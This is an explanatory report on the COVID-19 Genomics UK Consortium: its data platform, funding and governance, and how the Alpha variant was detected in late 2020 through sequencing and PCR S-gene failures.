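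The institute bought extra robots so that a breakdown or a shortage of parts wouldn't stop the work, automated its reports to the government, and tracked the whole process from test to upload. It isn't clear which of these changes made the most difference. Ariani admits that their effects were hard to separate because something else was usually changing at the same time. Some of the delay was also outside the institute's control, because getting samples and their metadata to the campus was difficult and sometimes slow.

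Six days was a good average for a national system, but much slower than the 24 to 48 hours that the builders say local sequencing made possible. They don't say hospitals typically got results that fast. The six-day average includes the Sanger Institute's huge number of community samples, so it is a poor guide to how long hospitals waited. Ward staff also needed results they could understand, but Marjanovic and colleagues found that the consortium had limited time and capacity to prepare results for the hospitals that supplied the samples.

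### Analyse first or publish first?

In June 2020 a group of researchers in the United States proposed a more open arrangement for public health agencies. A laboratory would upload its raw reads to a public archive or a commercial cloud service. Freely available software would assemble the genome and then automatically send it to a public database. Each agency would keep patient information in a private database, linked to the public one by a reference number. Highly sensitive genomes could go to a private repository instead.

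The main attraction of this plan is that anyone could check or repeat an analysis, and agencies with little money could use the same tools as rich ones. It would also work for many diseases and wouldn't depend on a single national platform.

*CLIMB-COVID* argues that sharing genomes through public databases would have been too slow, because these could take up to a few days to make a new genome available and COG-UK wanted to process genomes within 24 hours. The consortium also wanted to catch errors before they reached international databases. Errors were a particular risk with so many laboratories using different methods. Since a genome entered the national analysis only if its laboratory had uploaded it, every member had a reason to share.

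The argument about speed is weaker than it looks, because a few more days would have made little difference to most users when the average genome took 20 days to reach the platform. The extra days would have mattered for urgent hospital samples, and for everyone once the average had fallen to six days. COG-UK's design also shifted some of the delay to scientists abroad, who had to wait for the consortium to release its genomes.

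A better argument for the closed system is that it let members analyse genomes together with information they couldn't publish, such as counties, sampling strategies and details about patients. This information was more useful next to the tree than in a separate database. Central analysis also let a small laboratory see how its samples fitted into the national picture without owning a powerful computer or employing a specialist. The American plan would have helped with the software, but each agency would still have had to connect its private data to the public genomes.

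In practice the two sides disagreed mostly about the order of the steps, since COG-UK also published its genomes and deposited the underlying reads in the European archive after removing any human fragments. Analysing first was probably the right choice for the UK in March 2020, because CLIMB already existed and its staff could adapt it in days. The builders credit their quick start to the earlier investment in CLIMB. A country without such a platform would have had a stronger case for using the public databases, at least until it could build one.

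## Who paid for COG-UK, and who made its decisions?

COG-UK received about £37 million in three rounds of funding, mostly from the state. The money went mainly on sequencing, while universities and other employers paid for most of the labour. The University of Cambridge held the grant, and committees of the 21 partners decided how the network would run.

### Three rounds of funding

Marjanovic and colleagues give these dates and amounts:

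| Received | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 April 2020 | About £20 million | National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), Medical Research Council (MRC) and Sanger Institute |
| January 2021 | £11.6 million | Testing Innovation Fund |
| April 2021 | £5 million | Test and Trace |

The NIHR funds health research on behalf of the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), so some accounts name the department as a funder instead. The department also ran the Testing Innovation Fund and Test and Trace, the testing and contact tracing programme. The MRC is part of UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder.

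Pandemic PACT's grant database entry, *COVID-19 Genomics UK Consortium (COG-UK)*, gives a more exact figure of £20.79 million for the first round. The MRC paid £6 million of this, and DHSC and Wellcome, the charitable foundation that funds the Sanger Institute, provided the other £14.79 million. The entry doesn't split that sum between them, so the state's exact share of total funding is uncertain. It was at least 60%, counting only the MRC's £6 million and the two later rounds.

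Most researchers who wanted MRC money for COVID-19 work had to compete for it. The MRC and its partners received 3,008 applications to the calls they ran in 2020 and funded 135. *COVID-19 response interim report* (Gale, Viney and colleagues, 2021) explains that the most urgent work could get money without competition if it had a sound business case and passed expert review. COG-UK probably took this route, because its proposal went straight to Vallance and the MRC's report lists it apart from the projects funded through the calls.

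The government announced the second round of funding in mid-November 2020, a month before ministers told the public about the Alpha variant, so Alpha wasn't the reason for it. The Wellcome Sanger Institute cited the growing second wave and the coming vaccines, which the virus might evolve to escape. Until then, the institute had been using its own funding from Wellcome to sequence the coronavirus.

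The first round was formally a research grant, though its main purpose was to supply genomes to the public health agencies. The second and third rounds, almost half the total funding, came from testing budgets. This made sense because COG-UK was by then providing something close to a routine service, which research funders were badly placed to pay for. The Treasury's emergency money for COVID-19 research covered only the 2020/21 financial year, and the MRC didn't know its funding position for the next year until June 2021, according to Gale and colleagues.

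### Why published totals differ

The three rounds add up to £36.6 million, but other sources give different figures. The lowest is $7.5 million, in Pandemic PACT, which counts only the MRC's contribution. The government's biography page *Professor Sharon Peacock CBE* gives £20 million, which is the first round alone. *SARS-CoV-2 genomic epidemiology*, a paper on why some countries sequenced more than others, gives "more than £30 million", which is probably the first two rounds. Research Professional News' *Independent report says long-term support is needed for UK public health genomics* gives £20 million, plus £17 million in the first half of 2021, which matches the £36.6 million total apart from rounding.

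The government announced £12.2 million for the second round, but Marjanovic and colleagues record £11.6 million. It isn't clear why the figures differ. The final award may have been smaller than the announcement, or some of the money may have gone directly to a partner. The announced figure and the exact size of the first round would add up to £38 million.

### What each genome cost

COG-UK sequenced a little over 800,000 genomes between April 2020 and the end of July 2021. Dividing £36.6 million by 800,000 gives about £46 per genome.

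The consortium also reported that its average cost of sequencing a sample fell from £56 to £40 over the same period. These figures cover sequencing alone and leave out labour and overheads, so they aren't directly comparable with the £46. That figure is all the money COG-UK received, including what it spent on equipment, computing and management, divided by the total number of genomes.

At £40 each, 800,000 genomes would cost £32 million, leaving £4.6 million of COG-UK's funding for everything else. The average must have been above £40, because the earlier genomes cost more, and an average of £46 would have used up all the funding. This rough estimate fits the University of Cambridge's statement that nearly all the funds went on sequencing. It also suggests that other budgets covered some of the costs, as Wellcome's funding did at the Sanger Institute.

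The £46 is an estimate. It would be too high if COG-UK still had money left in July 2021, which is possible because the first grant ran until 2023, and too low if some of the 800,000 samples never produced a usable genome. The 800,000 figure comes from invoices and budget spreadsheets, so it may include failed samples. If a fifth of them failed, which is within the range the Sanger Institute reported for its own work, each usable genome cost about £57.

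Marjanovic and colleagues credit the fall in sequencing costs partly to better equipment, methods and skills. Larger volumes probably also lowered the cost per sample, because a sequencing machine costs much the same to run whether it is full or half empty. *Genomics costing tool* reports trials of a budgeting tool in public health laboratories in Africa, Europe and the Eastern Mediterranean, where the cost per sample fell significantly as laboratories processed more. COG-UK's costs also varied between laboratories, partly because some were much larger than others.

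### The work COG-UK didn't pay for

These figures leave out most of the wages, because most members were volunteers whose own institutions kept paying them. The institutions also didn't bill COG-UK for overheads such as buildings and electricity, and many lent their equipment. The equipment loans were a substantial contribution, since a single top-end sequencer could cost £474,373, plus £55,641 a year to maintain, according to *SARS-CoV-2 genomic epidemiology*.

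If 200 of the 600 or so contributors had worked on COG-UK full time for the 16 months to July 2021, and each had cost their employer £50,000 a year, their wages would have come to £13.3 million. Including them would raise the cost of a genome from £46 to about £62. The 200 and the £50,000 are invented for illustration, and the real number of full-time workers could have been much higher or lower.

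The University of Cambridge describes much of this work as done "at no extra cost to the public purse". That is true only in the sense that the government didn't have to find new money. The state was already paying some of the salaries through other grants. The MRC (2023), in a review of its pandemic work, reports that 116 of its existing projects turned to COVID-19 and spent £29.9 million on it. Its virus research centre in Glasgow, some of whose scientists took part in COG-UK, moved all of its more than 240 research staff to the pandemic. Only part of this effort went into sequencing, but it shows how the state could pay for much COVID-19 work without a new budget. The scientists' other research also had to wait, and no budget records that loss.

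Marjanovic and colleagues found that people joined COG-UK out of altruism and scientific curiosity. Relying on their goodwill helped COG-UK start quickly but was less suitable for a service that had to run every week for years. Staff worked at an unprecedented pace, often without any COG-UK funding, and the evaluators thought this constant "fire-fighting" was unlikely to be sustainable. COG-UK could also do little to stop volunteers from going back to their own research, or their universities from starting to ask for money.

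### How a grant became a network

Peacock was the principal investigator on the grant, which made her responsible for delivering what the proposal promised. Cambridge held the money and passed it to the other partners under a consortium agreement, a contract between them. It also drew up the data-sharing agreements and the ethics documents. In her evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry, Peacock describes a small management team in Cambridge and these decision-making and advisory groups:

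| Group | Members | Meetings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations meeting | A representative of each of the 21 partners | At least weekly |
| Steering committee | Representatives of the universities, the Sanger Institute, the four public health agencies and the MRC | Fortnightly |
| External advisory group | Scientific experts from outside the consortium | At least every three months |
| Sub-groups | Members working on one task, such as software, data management or more efficient sequencing | Reported to the weekly operations meeting |

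The operations meeting and the steering committee made the decisions that affected the whole network. Sub-groups could work independently and try their own solutions, as long as they reported their progress. Regional groups were given some responsibilities and made their own decisions. The consortium held separate weekly meetings with the Sanger Institute, and other weekly meetings about how to get samples from hospitals and test centres to the right laboratory.

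To help with these decisions, members received weekly reports on turnaround times and on the percentage of samples sequenced from each nation. Marjanovic and colleagues found that the reports were useful for managing the network without much bureaucracy.

Peacock was responsible for the grant, but most people in the network worked for other institutions and she couldn't give them orders. A plan that the partners disliked would have been hard to carry out. She called the network a "cooperative", and told the University of Cambridge that she had "cringed" when a newspaper described two senior scientists as members of her group, because both led their own teams.

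The government had less direct control over COG-UK than its share of the funding might suggest. Peacock's description of the steering committee includes no minister and no separate seat for Test and Trace. The state's representatives were the MRC and the public health agencies, including PHE, which was part of DHSC. The agencies therefore had a say in how COG-UK worked as well as receiving its results, while the scientists kept considerable freedom to choose their methods.

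### Why the legal form mattered

Because COG-UK was not a legal entity, it couldn't employ anyone, sign a contract or own a sequencer. Marjanovic and colleagues found that this added to the early delays in contracts and policies.

The partners could have set up a company or charity, but in March 2020 they would first have had to agree on its directors, its liabilities and who owned the data. An existing university could accept a grant immediately and already had lawyers, accountants and an ethics process. Using Cambridge was probably the right choice for a quick start. The case for a separate organisation became stronger as COG-UK grew and it was clear that the country would need sequencing for years.

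### Payment and credit

Peacock couldn't order other institutions to share their data, so COG-UK gave them reasons to do so. The most direct was its rule that it would pay laboratories for sequencing only after they uploaded the data. Scientists sometimes hold back data until they have published a paper about it, but a laboratory that did so would have had to cover its own sequencing costs. The rule was easy to enforce because the platform recorded every upload.

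The rule did less to encourage speed. Marjanovic and colleagues mention no bonus for uploading quickly, though the weekly turnaround reports may have put some pressure on slow laboratories.

Most individual scientists received no money from COG-UK, but they could get credit for their work. Universities hire and promote scientists largely on their publications, so months spent preparing other people's samples can damage a career. COG-UK's policy was to list everyone who helped produce its data as an author on its publications. Its members produced 51 academic papers in the first 16 months. One of them, *Recurrent emergence of SARS-CoV-2 spike deletion H69/V70*, has a separate section with a very long list of the consortium members' names.

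The evaluators thought this policy helped compensate people for their time away from other research. It was fairer than crediting only the scientists who wrote the papers. But an employer can't tell from a list of hundreds of names what each person did, and a place on it was probably worth much less to a junior researcher than a paper of their own.

### Disagreements inside the network

The MRC praises COG-UK for uniting partners with "contrasting approaches and different goals", though it had a reason to be generous because it was one of the funders. Marjanovic and colleagues also found that relationships were mostly good, but they learned of two disagreements about sequencing in their interviews.

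The founders had chosen to sequence both centrally and locally, which left open how many samples should go to each. Central sequencing kept the cost per sample down, while local sequencing was faster for hospitals and kept skills and equipment spread around the country. Most samples went to the Sanger Institute, partly because it handled those from the Lighthouse Labs.

The choice also affected where the money went, and the partners described the second round of funding differently. The Wellcome Sanger Institute said the £12.2 million would support its own contribution to a national surveillance system. The Quadram Institute (2020), a smaller partner in Norwich, said it would be "shared across COG-UK" and support Quadram's work. The University of Cambridge later called it an award to Peacock. All three descriptions can be true, because Peacock led a consortium that included both institutes.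 Institutions also like to stress their own part in press releases, so the wording is weak evidence of a quarrel. But it does show how hard it would have been for an outsider to tell who was getting what.

The other disagreement was about which samples to sequence. Some people thought certain public health agencies had more influence over this than others. Marjanovic and colleagues describe such complaints as rare and don't name the agencies. The choice mattered because, for most of its existence, COG-UK couldn't sequence every positive sample. If one nation received more than its share of the capacity, a new lineage in another might go unnoticed for longer.

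It is hard to judge whether the complaints were justified. England has about 84% of the UK's population, so even a fair system would have sequenced far more samples from England than from the other three nations combined. PHE was also the largest agency, and the Sanger Institute's announcement in November 2020 describes Peacock as a director of science at PHE as well as the director of COG-UK. Her connections to PHE helped COG-UK work with it, but they could also have made the other agencies wonder whether they had an equal voice. The evaluation contains no evidence that she favoured England.

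COG-UK responded to both disagreements by revising its sampling strategy over time and giving partners more chances to discuss it. The weekly figures for each nation also let the agencies check whether they were getting a fair share. But the consortium couldn't settle every such question internally. During 2021 the government was replacing PHE with UKHSA, and Marjanovic and colleagues found that the reorganisation made it harder to keep the four nations working together.

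## How was the Alpha variant found, and how quickly?

Scientists recognised the Alpha variant on 8 December 2020, 79 days after somebody in Kent gave the first known sample of it. COG-UK had sequenced that sample by early October, so its database held a genome of the variant for about two months before anyone knew it mattered. After that, PHE and academic scientists wrote up their evidence in two days, and nine days later the prime minister announced new restrictions for London and much of the South East.

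Most of the dates below come from the UK government's *New variant SRS-CoV-2* (2020), a draft paper for ministers, and The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020).

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 September 2020 | A person in Swale, Kent, gives the first known sample |
| 21 September | A person in Bromley, south London, gives the second |
| Early October | A laboratory sequences the first sample |
| 5 November | England's second national lockdown begins |
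| Late November | PHE sees that cases in Kent are rising despite the lockdown |
| 8 December | Scientists connect the rise with an unusual cluster of genomes |
| 10 December | They set out their evidence in a note |
| 11 December | An expert committee discusses the variant, and health ministers hear of it |
| 14 December | The health secretary tells Parliament |
| 18 December | PHE designates it a variant of concern |
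| 19 December | The prime minister announces tighter restrictions |

### Rising cases in Kent

By 20 November the lockdown was working in almost every part of England, but cases in Kent and Medway were rising. Susan Hopkins, an epidemiologist at PHE, later said at a press briefing that her colleagues first looked for an ordinary cause, such as outbreaks in workplaces or in one group of the population. They found none, so they looked at the virus's genomes.

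In UKHSA's *Disease Detectives* (2021), Meera Chand and Richard Myers, two of the PHE scientists who did this, say they expected the samples from Kent to fall into many small clusters, each slightly different from the others. Instead, about half were extremely similar to each other and had many more mutations than the usual rate of two a month would produce.

Other scientists had noticed the same genomes without knowing about the investigation in Kent. Hill, Du Plessis and colleagues (2022) write that COG-UK detected the cluster separately in its own data. In Cambridge, Steven Kemp was studying the virus of a patient with a weakened immune system who had been infected for more than three months. Every few days he searched a global database for the mutations that had appeared in this patient. In late November he found several of them together in many new genomes, mostly from Britain. On 2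 December he sent the virologist Ravindra Gupta a list of the most troubling ones, according to the Deccan Herald.

At one of their regular meetings, on 8 December, PHE and genome scientists connected the rise in Kent with the strange genomes. They now had a possible explanation for the rise and a reason to worry about the genomes.

### The note of 10 December

*Expanding cluster of a SARS-COV-2 variant in Kent and London* (Chand, Myers and colleagues, 2020) set out the evidence in four pages. Nick Loman and Andrew Rambaut, two academics in COG-UK, were among the co-authors.

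Kent had 6,130 cases in the period investigators examined, and COG-UK had sequenced 255 of them, or 4%. In the week of 10 to 18 November, investigators found a cluster of 117 similar genomes. If these were all among the 255, they made up 46% of the county's sequenced genomes, close to the "about 50%" that Chand remembered. On the national family tree, the Kent cluster belonged to a larger one of 962 genomes, concentrated in Kent and north-east London.

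The cluster didn't seem to come from one heavily sampled outbreak. Sheila Bird, a statistician formerly at the University of Cambridge, concluded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PHE’s technical briefing document on the novel SARS-COV-2 variant* (2020) that the Kent samples were probably routine. Chand and colleagues left hospital samples out of their growth estimate and gave more weight to samples from areas where laboratories had sequenced a smaller share of cases.

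To estimate the variant's growth, they tracked the mutation N501Y, which changes one building block of the spike protein. The virus uses this protein to attach to human cells, and earlier experiments had shown that N501Y strengthens the attachment. Over two weeks in mid-November, the variant's estimated weekly growth was 60% greater than that of other variants in the region (95% confidence interval 30% to 89%). This means that the odds, the number of cases with the mutation divided by the number without it, rose by about 60% a week. For example, 25 cases with the mutation for every 100 without it would become about 40 for every 100 a week later.

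They also compared 40 local authorities in the East and South East of England. Areas where N501Y was ten percentage points more common in mid-November had about 50 more weekly cases per 100,000 people in early December. Areas with little N501Y had about as many cases as the rest of the UK.

None of this proved that the variant spread more easily. It might have reached Kent and London by chance and grown because people there were mixing more. The researchers thought N501Y might be making the virus more transmissible, alone or with another mutation, but they called their investigation preliminary. They asked for more sequencing in Kent and London, samples from which to grow the virus, laboratory experiments and a full risk assessment. Three days later, the draft paper for ministers still said that nobody knew whether the variant had caused the extra cases.

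### What a 4% sample can show

Sequencing one case in 25 sounds like very little, but it is enough to pick up a new variant early. Suppose each case has a 4% chance of being sequenced. The chance of missing any one case is 0.96, and the chance of missing all of *n* cases is 0.96 multiplied by itself *n* times. With 57 cases:

1 − 0.96^57 ≈ 0.90

The laboratories would therefore have a 90% chance of sequencing at least one of the 57. They would have a 50% chance after 17 cases and a 99% chance after 113. These figures count only people who tested positive, so the number of infections would be higher. The calculation assumes that the laboratories choose samples at random. If they receive few samples from the area where a variant starts, it can cause many more cases before they detect it.

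COG-UK seems to have got its first sample of Alpha quite early. From the differences between Alpha genomes, Hill and colleagues estimated that their most recent common ancestor lived around 28 August 2020, with a range from 15 August to 9 September, so the first sample came about three weeks after the variant started to spread steadily. But to tell that a variant is growing, analysts need many genomes from several weeks rather than just one, and they need them soon.

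Speed was the bigger weakness. Chand and colleagues warned that their genomic data were two to three weeks old. If a variant's odds grow 1.6-fold each week, they increase by 1.6² ≈ 2.6 times in two weeks and by 1.6³ ≈ 4.1 times in three. The table shows what this does to the variant's share of cases:

| Share in the latest genomes | True share if the genomes are two weeks old | True share if they are three weeks old |
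| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 12% | 18% |
| 20% | 39% | 51% |
| 50% | 72% | 80% |

When an official read that one case in five was the new variant, the true share might already have been one in two. Uncertainty in the growth rate makes the true share even harder to judge, because the lag could hide a rise of anywhere from 1.7 times (two weeks at 30% a week, the bottom of the confidence interval) to 6.8 times (three weeks at 89% a week, the top).

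An official reviewing the draft paper for ministers marked the sentence about the lag as "a really important point" for them to understand. The paper reports 1,108 confirmed cases in nearly 60 local authorities by 13 December. Because only a small share of cases had been sequenced, it estimates that the true number was at least 10,000.

### A faster signal from PCR tests

The investigators got around the lag by using a peculiarity of one PCR test. Some of the Lighthouse Labs used a test called TaqPath, which detects three stretches of the virus's genome. One of these is in the S gene, the gene for the spike protein. Alpha lacks six letters of genetic code where this part of the test attaches, so a sample of Alpha tests positive for the other two stretches but not for this one. This pattern is called S-gene target failure. The patient still gets a correct positive result, because two stretches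 are enough.

In mid-November, staff at the Lighthouse Labs in Alderley Park and Milton Keynes noticed that the pattern was becoming more common (Gravagnuolo, Faqih and colleagues, 2021, *High throughput diagnostics and dynamic risk assessment of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern*). Chand recalls that the laboratories at first suspected a fault in the test. When her team learned of the problem, they realised the laboratories had been recording probable cases of the variant all along.

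The test results were available sooner than genomes and covered many more people. The laboratories had targets of 24 or 48 hours, so results were available within a day or two of the swab arriving. Between 26 November and 13 December, 35% of all positive Pillar 2 tests had S-gene results, nearly nine times the share of cases that COG-UK had sequenced in Kent.

With these results, investigators could track the variant's spread almost day by day. Gravagnuolo and colleagues mapped the failures that Alderley Park recorded in December. On 6 December they were thinly scattered. By 10 December there were many along the south-east coast and some around Liverpool and Manchester. By the 13th cases were increasing in London, Birmingham and Bristol, and by the 21st the variant had reached every major urban area. At the start of January it made up 70% of the laboratory's positive samples.

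Sequencing was needed to interpret the signal, because other lineages also lacked the six letters. Public Health England's *Investigation of novel SARS-COV-2 variant* reports that in the week beginning 12 October, 3% of the 116 Pillar 2 genomes with the deletion were Alpha. The share rose to 15% a week later and was more than 97% from mid-November, so by then nearly every S-gene failure was a case of Alpha. Samples with very little virus can also fail the S-gene part of the test, which is less sensitive than the other two. Gravagnuolo and colleagues therefore counted only samples in which at least two parts of the test had given a clear result.

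By luck, the deletion fell where the test attached. Peacock called this "very fortuitous" in an interview with Lovett (2020) for *How UK was able to detect new coronavirus variant so quickly*. The test continued to help distinguish new variants for more than a year. Delta, which replaced Alpha, had an intact S gene, so a successful S-gene result became the sign of a new variant. The first version of Omicron had the deletion again. By mid-2022, several variants were circulating at once, and a test with two possible outcomes could no longer tell them apart.

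### How much faster did Alpha spread?

By the end of December, researchers had much better evidence that the variant was more transmissible. Volz, Mishra and colleagues (2020) compared it with the rest of the virus population in several ways, starting with 1,904 genomes of the variant and 48,128 others from October to early December. The odds that a genome was the variant grew by about 50% with each generation of infections, which they assumed lasted 6.5 days.

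They then used about 275,000 test results to compare S-gene failures with other positive tests in 42 health service areas over four weeks, which gave 168 comparisons. In 97 of them, S-gene failures rose while other cases fell, and the opposite happened in one. This is strong evidence that the variant's growth was not due to chance, because a variant that had spread in Kent by luck would not keep outgrowing other variants in area after area under the same restrictions.

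The comparison also showed that the variant often grew where other lineages shrank. This helped rule out the explanation that people with the variant infected as many others as people with other lineages did, only sooner. In that case, the variant would have grown faster where the epidemic was growing, but also shrunk faster where the epidemic was shrinking.

Volz and colleagues estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when this is above 1. During the November lockdown it was about 1.45 for the variant, with a wide range of 0.91 to 1.89, and 0.92 for other lineages. Across all their methods, the variant's reproduction number was 1.4 to 1.8 times that of other lineages. They warned that the estimate came from a period of heavy social distancing and might not apply elsewhere.

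A team led by Nicholas Davies at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine reached a similar result. The team fitted several statistical models to the variant's growth and fitted a simulation of the epidemic to data such as hospital admissions and deaths. Gravagnuolo and colleagues quote the published estimate that the variant's reproduction number was 43% to 90% higher than that of earlier variants. Including uncertainty, the separate estimates range from 38% to 130%.

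On 18 December, the government's advisers had put the figure more precisely, at 71% higher transmission, with an interval of 67% to 75%. Newspapers shortened this to "70 per cent more infectious". By April 2021, PHE's scientists thought about 50% was more likely. The December interval was evidently too narrow, perhaps because it covered the statistical error in one analysis but not the differences between methods.

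The note of 10 December proved more accurate. *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* used many more genomes and found that Alpha grew 1.52 times as much as an older lineage every 5.1 days. That is a growth advantage of about 78% a week, which is within the note's interval of 30% to 89%. The note's rough but usable estimate had taken two days to produce, using old data from 4% of cases.

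### From the note to new restrictions

On 11 December the New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group, a committee of experts, discussed the variant. Neil Ferguson, a member of the group and an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, thought the variant would "almost certainly" force another lockdown, and sent a warning to the chief scientific adviser. Officials told health ministers about the variant the same day.

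Matt Hancock, the health secretary, announced the variant in Parliament on 14 December. At the time, scientists described it as something to watch. The committee saw more data on 18 December, and Public Health England raised the variant from "under investigation" to "of concern" the same day, according to its *Investigation of novel SARS-CoV-2 variant*. On 19 December Boris Johnson, the prime minister, put London and large parts of the South East under a new fourth tier of restrictions and cut back plans to let families meet at Christmas.

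Tier 4 restrictions weren't enough to control Alpha. Government scientists said by 22 December that controlling it would take strict measures, including closing schools. Daily cases in England peaked at 72,088 on 29 December, and Johnson announced a third national lockdown on 4 January 2021. It was stricter than November's lockdown and, unlike that one, closed schools to most children. Alpha then declined in 93% of local authorities.

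The first new restrictions came 11 days after the variant was recognised, and a lockdown followed 16 days later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* criticises all four UK governments, finding that they took no action until infections had reached a critical level, even though a more transmissible variant was "entirely foreseeable". The finding concerns ministers more than scientists, but if a variant was so foreseeable, it is also fair to ask why nobody had arranged to look for one systematically.

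### Why did it take 79 days?

Laboratory work explains only a small part of the delay. It took about two weeks to produce a genome from the first sample, and that genome was already in the database for the remaining nine weeks or so.

At first there was very little evidence of the variant. Of the 915 people in the national cluster for whom PHE had records, four gave their samples in September, 79 in October and 828 in November. An analyst in mid-October would have had a handful of unusual genomes among many thousands. Because of the lag, most of the November genomes became available only in late November or December.

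Scientists had good reason to wait for signs that the lineage was spreading, because a single strange genome can have an ordinary explanation. The genomes' oddness might still have been a clue, since Alpha had 23 mutations that separated it from its relatives, and almost no intermediate forms. Hill and colleagues examined one October sample that seemed to be halfway between Alpha and an older lineage, and concluded that it probably came from a patient with two infections at once or from laboratory contamination. They think Alpha most likely evolved in somebody with a very long infection. Such patients can also produce heavily mutated viruses that don't spread, as seems to have happened in the Cambridge case.

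The lockdown then hid Alpha's growth. In 78% of English local authorities, Alpha grew during November while the other lineages shrank. Because the others were so much more common, total cases fell, and the country appeared to be bringing the epidemic under control. Case numbers revealed Alpha's growth only in places like Kent, where it already made up a large share of cases.

Scientists' expectations also played a part. For nearly a year they had seen only small changes in the virus, and many had told the public that mutations rarely matter. Gupta recalled that at the end of November people were thinking about vaccines, and "there was no whiff of new variants". There was also no established procedure for assessing a suspicious lineage. Chand said December was the first time PHE had brought together all the specialists needed to evaluate a variant quickly.

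The last obstacle was that different people held different parts of the evidence. By late November, PHE's epidemiologists knew about Kent, the Lighthouse Labs knew about the failing S-gene results, and some genome scientists had seen the new cluster. According to Gravagnuolo and colleagues, the Sanger Institute had also confirmed by then that the mutations now known to define Alpha caused the failures. Their paper came out months later, so they may be dating to November some of what people learned only in December. If they are right, the Sanger Institute had connected two parts of the evidence a week or more before the meeting on 8 December, but this didn't lead anyone to raise the alarm.

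These causes overlap, so it isn't possible to say how many days each one added. The scarcity of genomes probably explains the delay in September and most of October. After that, the lag, the misleading fall in cases and the scattered evidence seem more important. Better organisation could have reduced the lag and the scattering.

### Would an automatic alarm have sounded sooner?

Cavallaro, Dyson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Spatio-temporal surveillance and early detection of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern*, using the S-gene results from Pillar 2. They went through the old data one day at a time and let their program use only information from that day or earlier.

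For each local authority, the program calculated how many S-gene failures to expect if they made up the same share of positive tests as over the previous 15 days, and compared this with the actual number. A single small area has so few tests that this comparison would often give a false alarm, so the program repeated it for a huge number of random combinations of neighbouring areas and recent days. An area's warning score was the percentage of combinations including it that had significantly more failures than expected. The researchers treated a score above 90% as an alarm.

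The first alarm for Alpha came on 15 October in Folkestone and Hythe, on the Kent coast, where five of that day's ten positive tests had S-gene failures. An alarm for the City of London followed on 7 November, as scores rose across London and the surrounding area. The two alarms came 54 and 31 days before the meeting on 8 December. When the researchers discarded half the test results, the Folkestone and Hythe alarm was delayed by 11 days and the City of London alarm by two days.

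The program also raised few obvious false alarms. The researchers found one clear candidate, in north-west England in early October, but it could have been a short-lived outbreak of another variant.

An alarm on 15 October would not have been enough for the UK to recognise Alpha. That week, Alpha accounted for only 3% of the sequenced viruses with the deletion. The share was presumably higher in Kent, but officials who saw the alarm would still have had reason to suspect one of the harmless lineages. Cavallaro and colleagues also chose S-gene results as their signal knowing that these had mattered. They acknowledge that their method benefits from hindsight, since nobody was expecting a new variant in October 2020 and a change in S-gene results would not have caused immediate concern.

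COG-UK could, however, have used an alarm to decide which samples to sequence first. If the Sanger Institute had received the samples from Folkestone and Hythe and taken its usual 19 days, the genomes would have been ready on about 3 November, five weeks before Alpha was actually recognised. If officials had waited for the alarm in London, the genomes would have been ready on about 26 November, 12 days before Alpha was recognised. Urgent sequencing would have been faster, but doubts about what a few genomes meant could have used up much of the time gained.

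So a well-designed alarm might have saved between two and five weeks. At 1.6-fold growth a week, Alpha's odds would have been 2.6 times lower two weeks earlier and about ten times lower five weeks earlier. But the alarm would have worked only because the TaqPath test happened to react to the variant. A system for finding any variant would have had to search the genomes for signs such as lineages with many new mutations or unusually fast growth. That search would have had fewer samples and a longer lag, and the study of S-gene results can't show how well it would have worked.

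### Who found it?

The Independent's *New coronavirus strain* reports that Hancock credited PHE with the discovery in his announcement. The draft paper for ministers also credited PHE, but a reviewer wrote in the margin, "My understanding COGUK did this." The reviewer also thought, with four question marks, that PHE was first notified only on 10 December. That can't be right if PHE took part in the meeting on the 8th, but it shows that within days of the discovery, people inside the government were unsure who had done what. Another comment was a prediction that a member of Parliament would eventually ask "who knew what when".

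Later accounts tend to favour the organisation that published them. The article in which Chand and Myers tell their story refers to "external academics" and never names COG-UK. Gravagnuolo and colleagues, who mostly worked for the Lighthouse Labs, call their combination of mass testing and sequencing pivotal. The University of Cambridge gives PHE more credit than one might expect, saying that COG-UK's scientists and PHE together were the first to realise how fast the variant was taking over.

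PHE and COG-UK seem to deserve shared credit. PHE's field investigators noticed that something was wrong in Kent and ruled out the ordinary explanations. If they hadn't, the cluster might have remained a curiosity for longer. COG-UK supplied all the genomes, the national tree that showed how unusual the cluster was, and several of the people who interpreted it. Without COG-UK's contribution, PHE would have known that cases were rising but would probably have kept looking for a cause in people's behaviour.

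The Lighthouse Labs contributed less to recognising the variant on 8 December, because the investigators learned what the S-gene failures meant only after they had identified it. The labs' results were more useful over the next ten days, when they showed that the variant had spread far beyond Kent. The labs had also tested the first known sample, at Milton Keynes, and supplied many of the samples that the Sanger Institute sequenced.

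COG-UK would probably have found Alpha without the investigation in Kent, since its analysts had already seen the cluster and Kemp had written to Gupta about the mutations six days before the meeting on 8 December. It is harder to say when they would have persuaded officials that the variant was urgent. PHE also belonged to COG-UK, and its scientists worked with the consortium's data. The meeting was routine, and the people who made the connection there already knew each other and could look at the same genomes.

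## How much difference did COG-UK make?

Because of COG-UK, the UK knew more about the virus than it otherwise would have, and some important decisions were based partly on that knowledge. Nobody has measured how many infections or deaths COG-UK prevented. In one study on hospital wards, researchers tried to measure an effect on infections and found none they could distinguish from chance.

### The evaluation that COG-UK commissioned

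RAND Europe produced the fullest assessment. In February 2021 Marjanovic and colleagues held two workshops to set out what the consortium was trying to achieve and what would count as evidence of success. COG-UK then gave them figures on its own work from March 2020 to July 2021. Between April and October 2021 they also interviewed people involved with the consortium in various roles.

They concluded that COG-UK had informed policy on borders, travel, lockdowns and social distancing. It had contributed to 36 reports by policymakers and public health bodies, in addition to the 18 it sent to SAGE. Its members also sat on several official committees. Hospitals, care homes and universities had used genomes to work out where outbreaks came from.

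The claims about vaccines are more modest. COG-UK's genomes helped other researchers assess how well a vaccine worked against a particular variant, but the consortium didn't develop any vaccines itself. The genomes also helped with research on convalescent plasma, a treatment that uses antibodies from recovered patients. The consortium estimated that it had taught more than 800 people to sequence, analyse or interpret genomes. It also bought equipment for a network of 17 sequencing sites, advised countries including Canada, France and the United States, and supported sequencing in 17 low- and middle-income countries.

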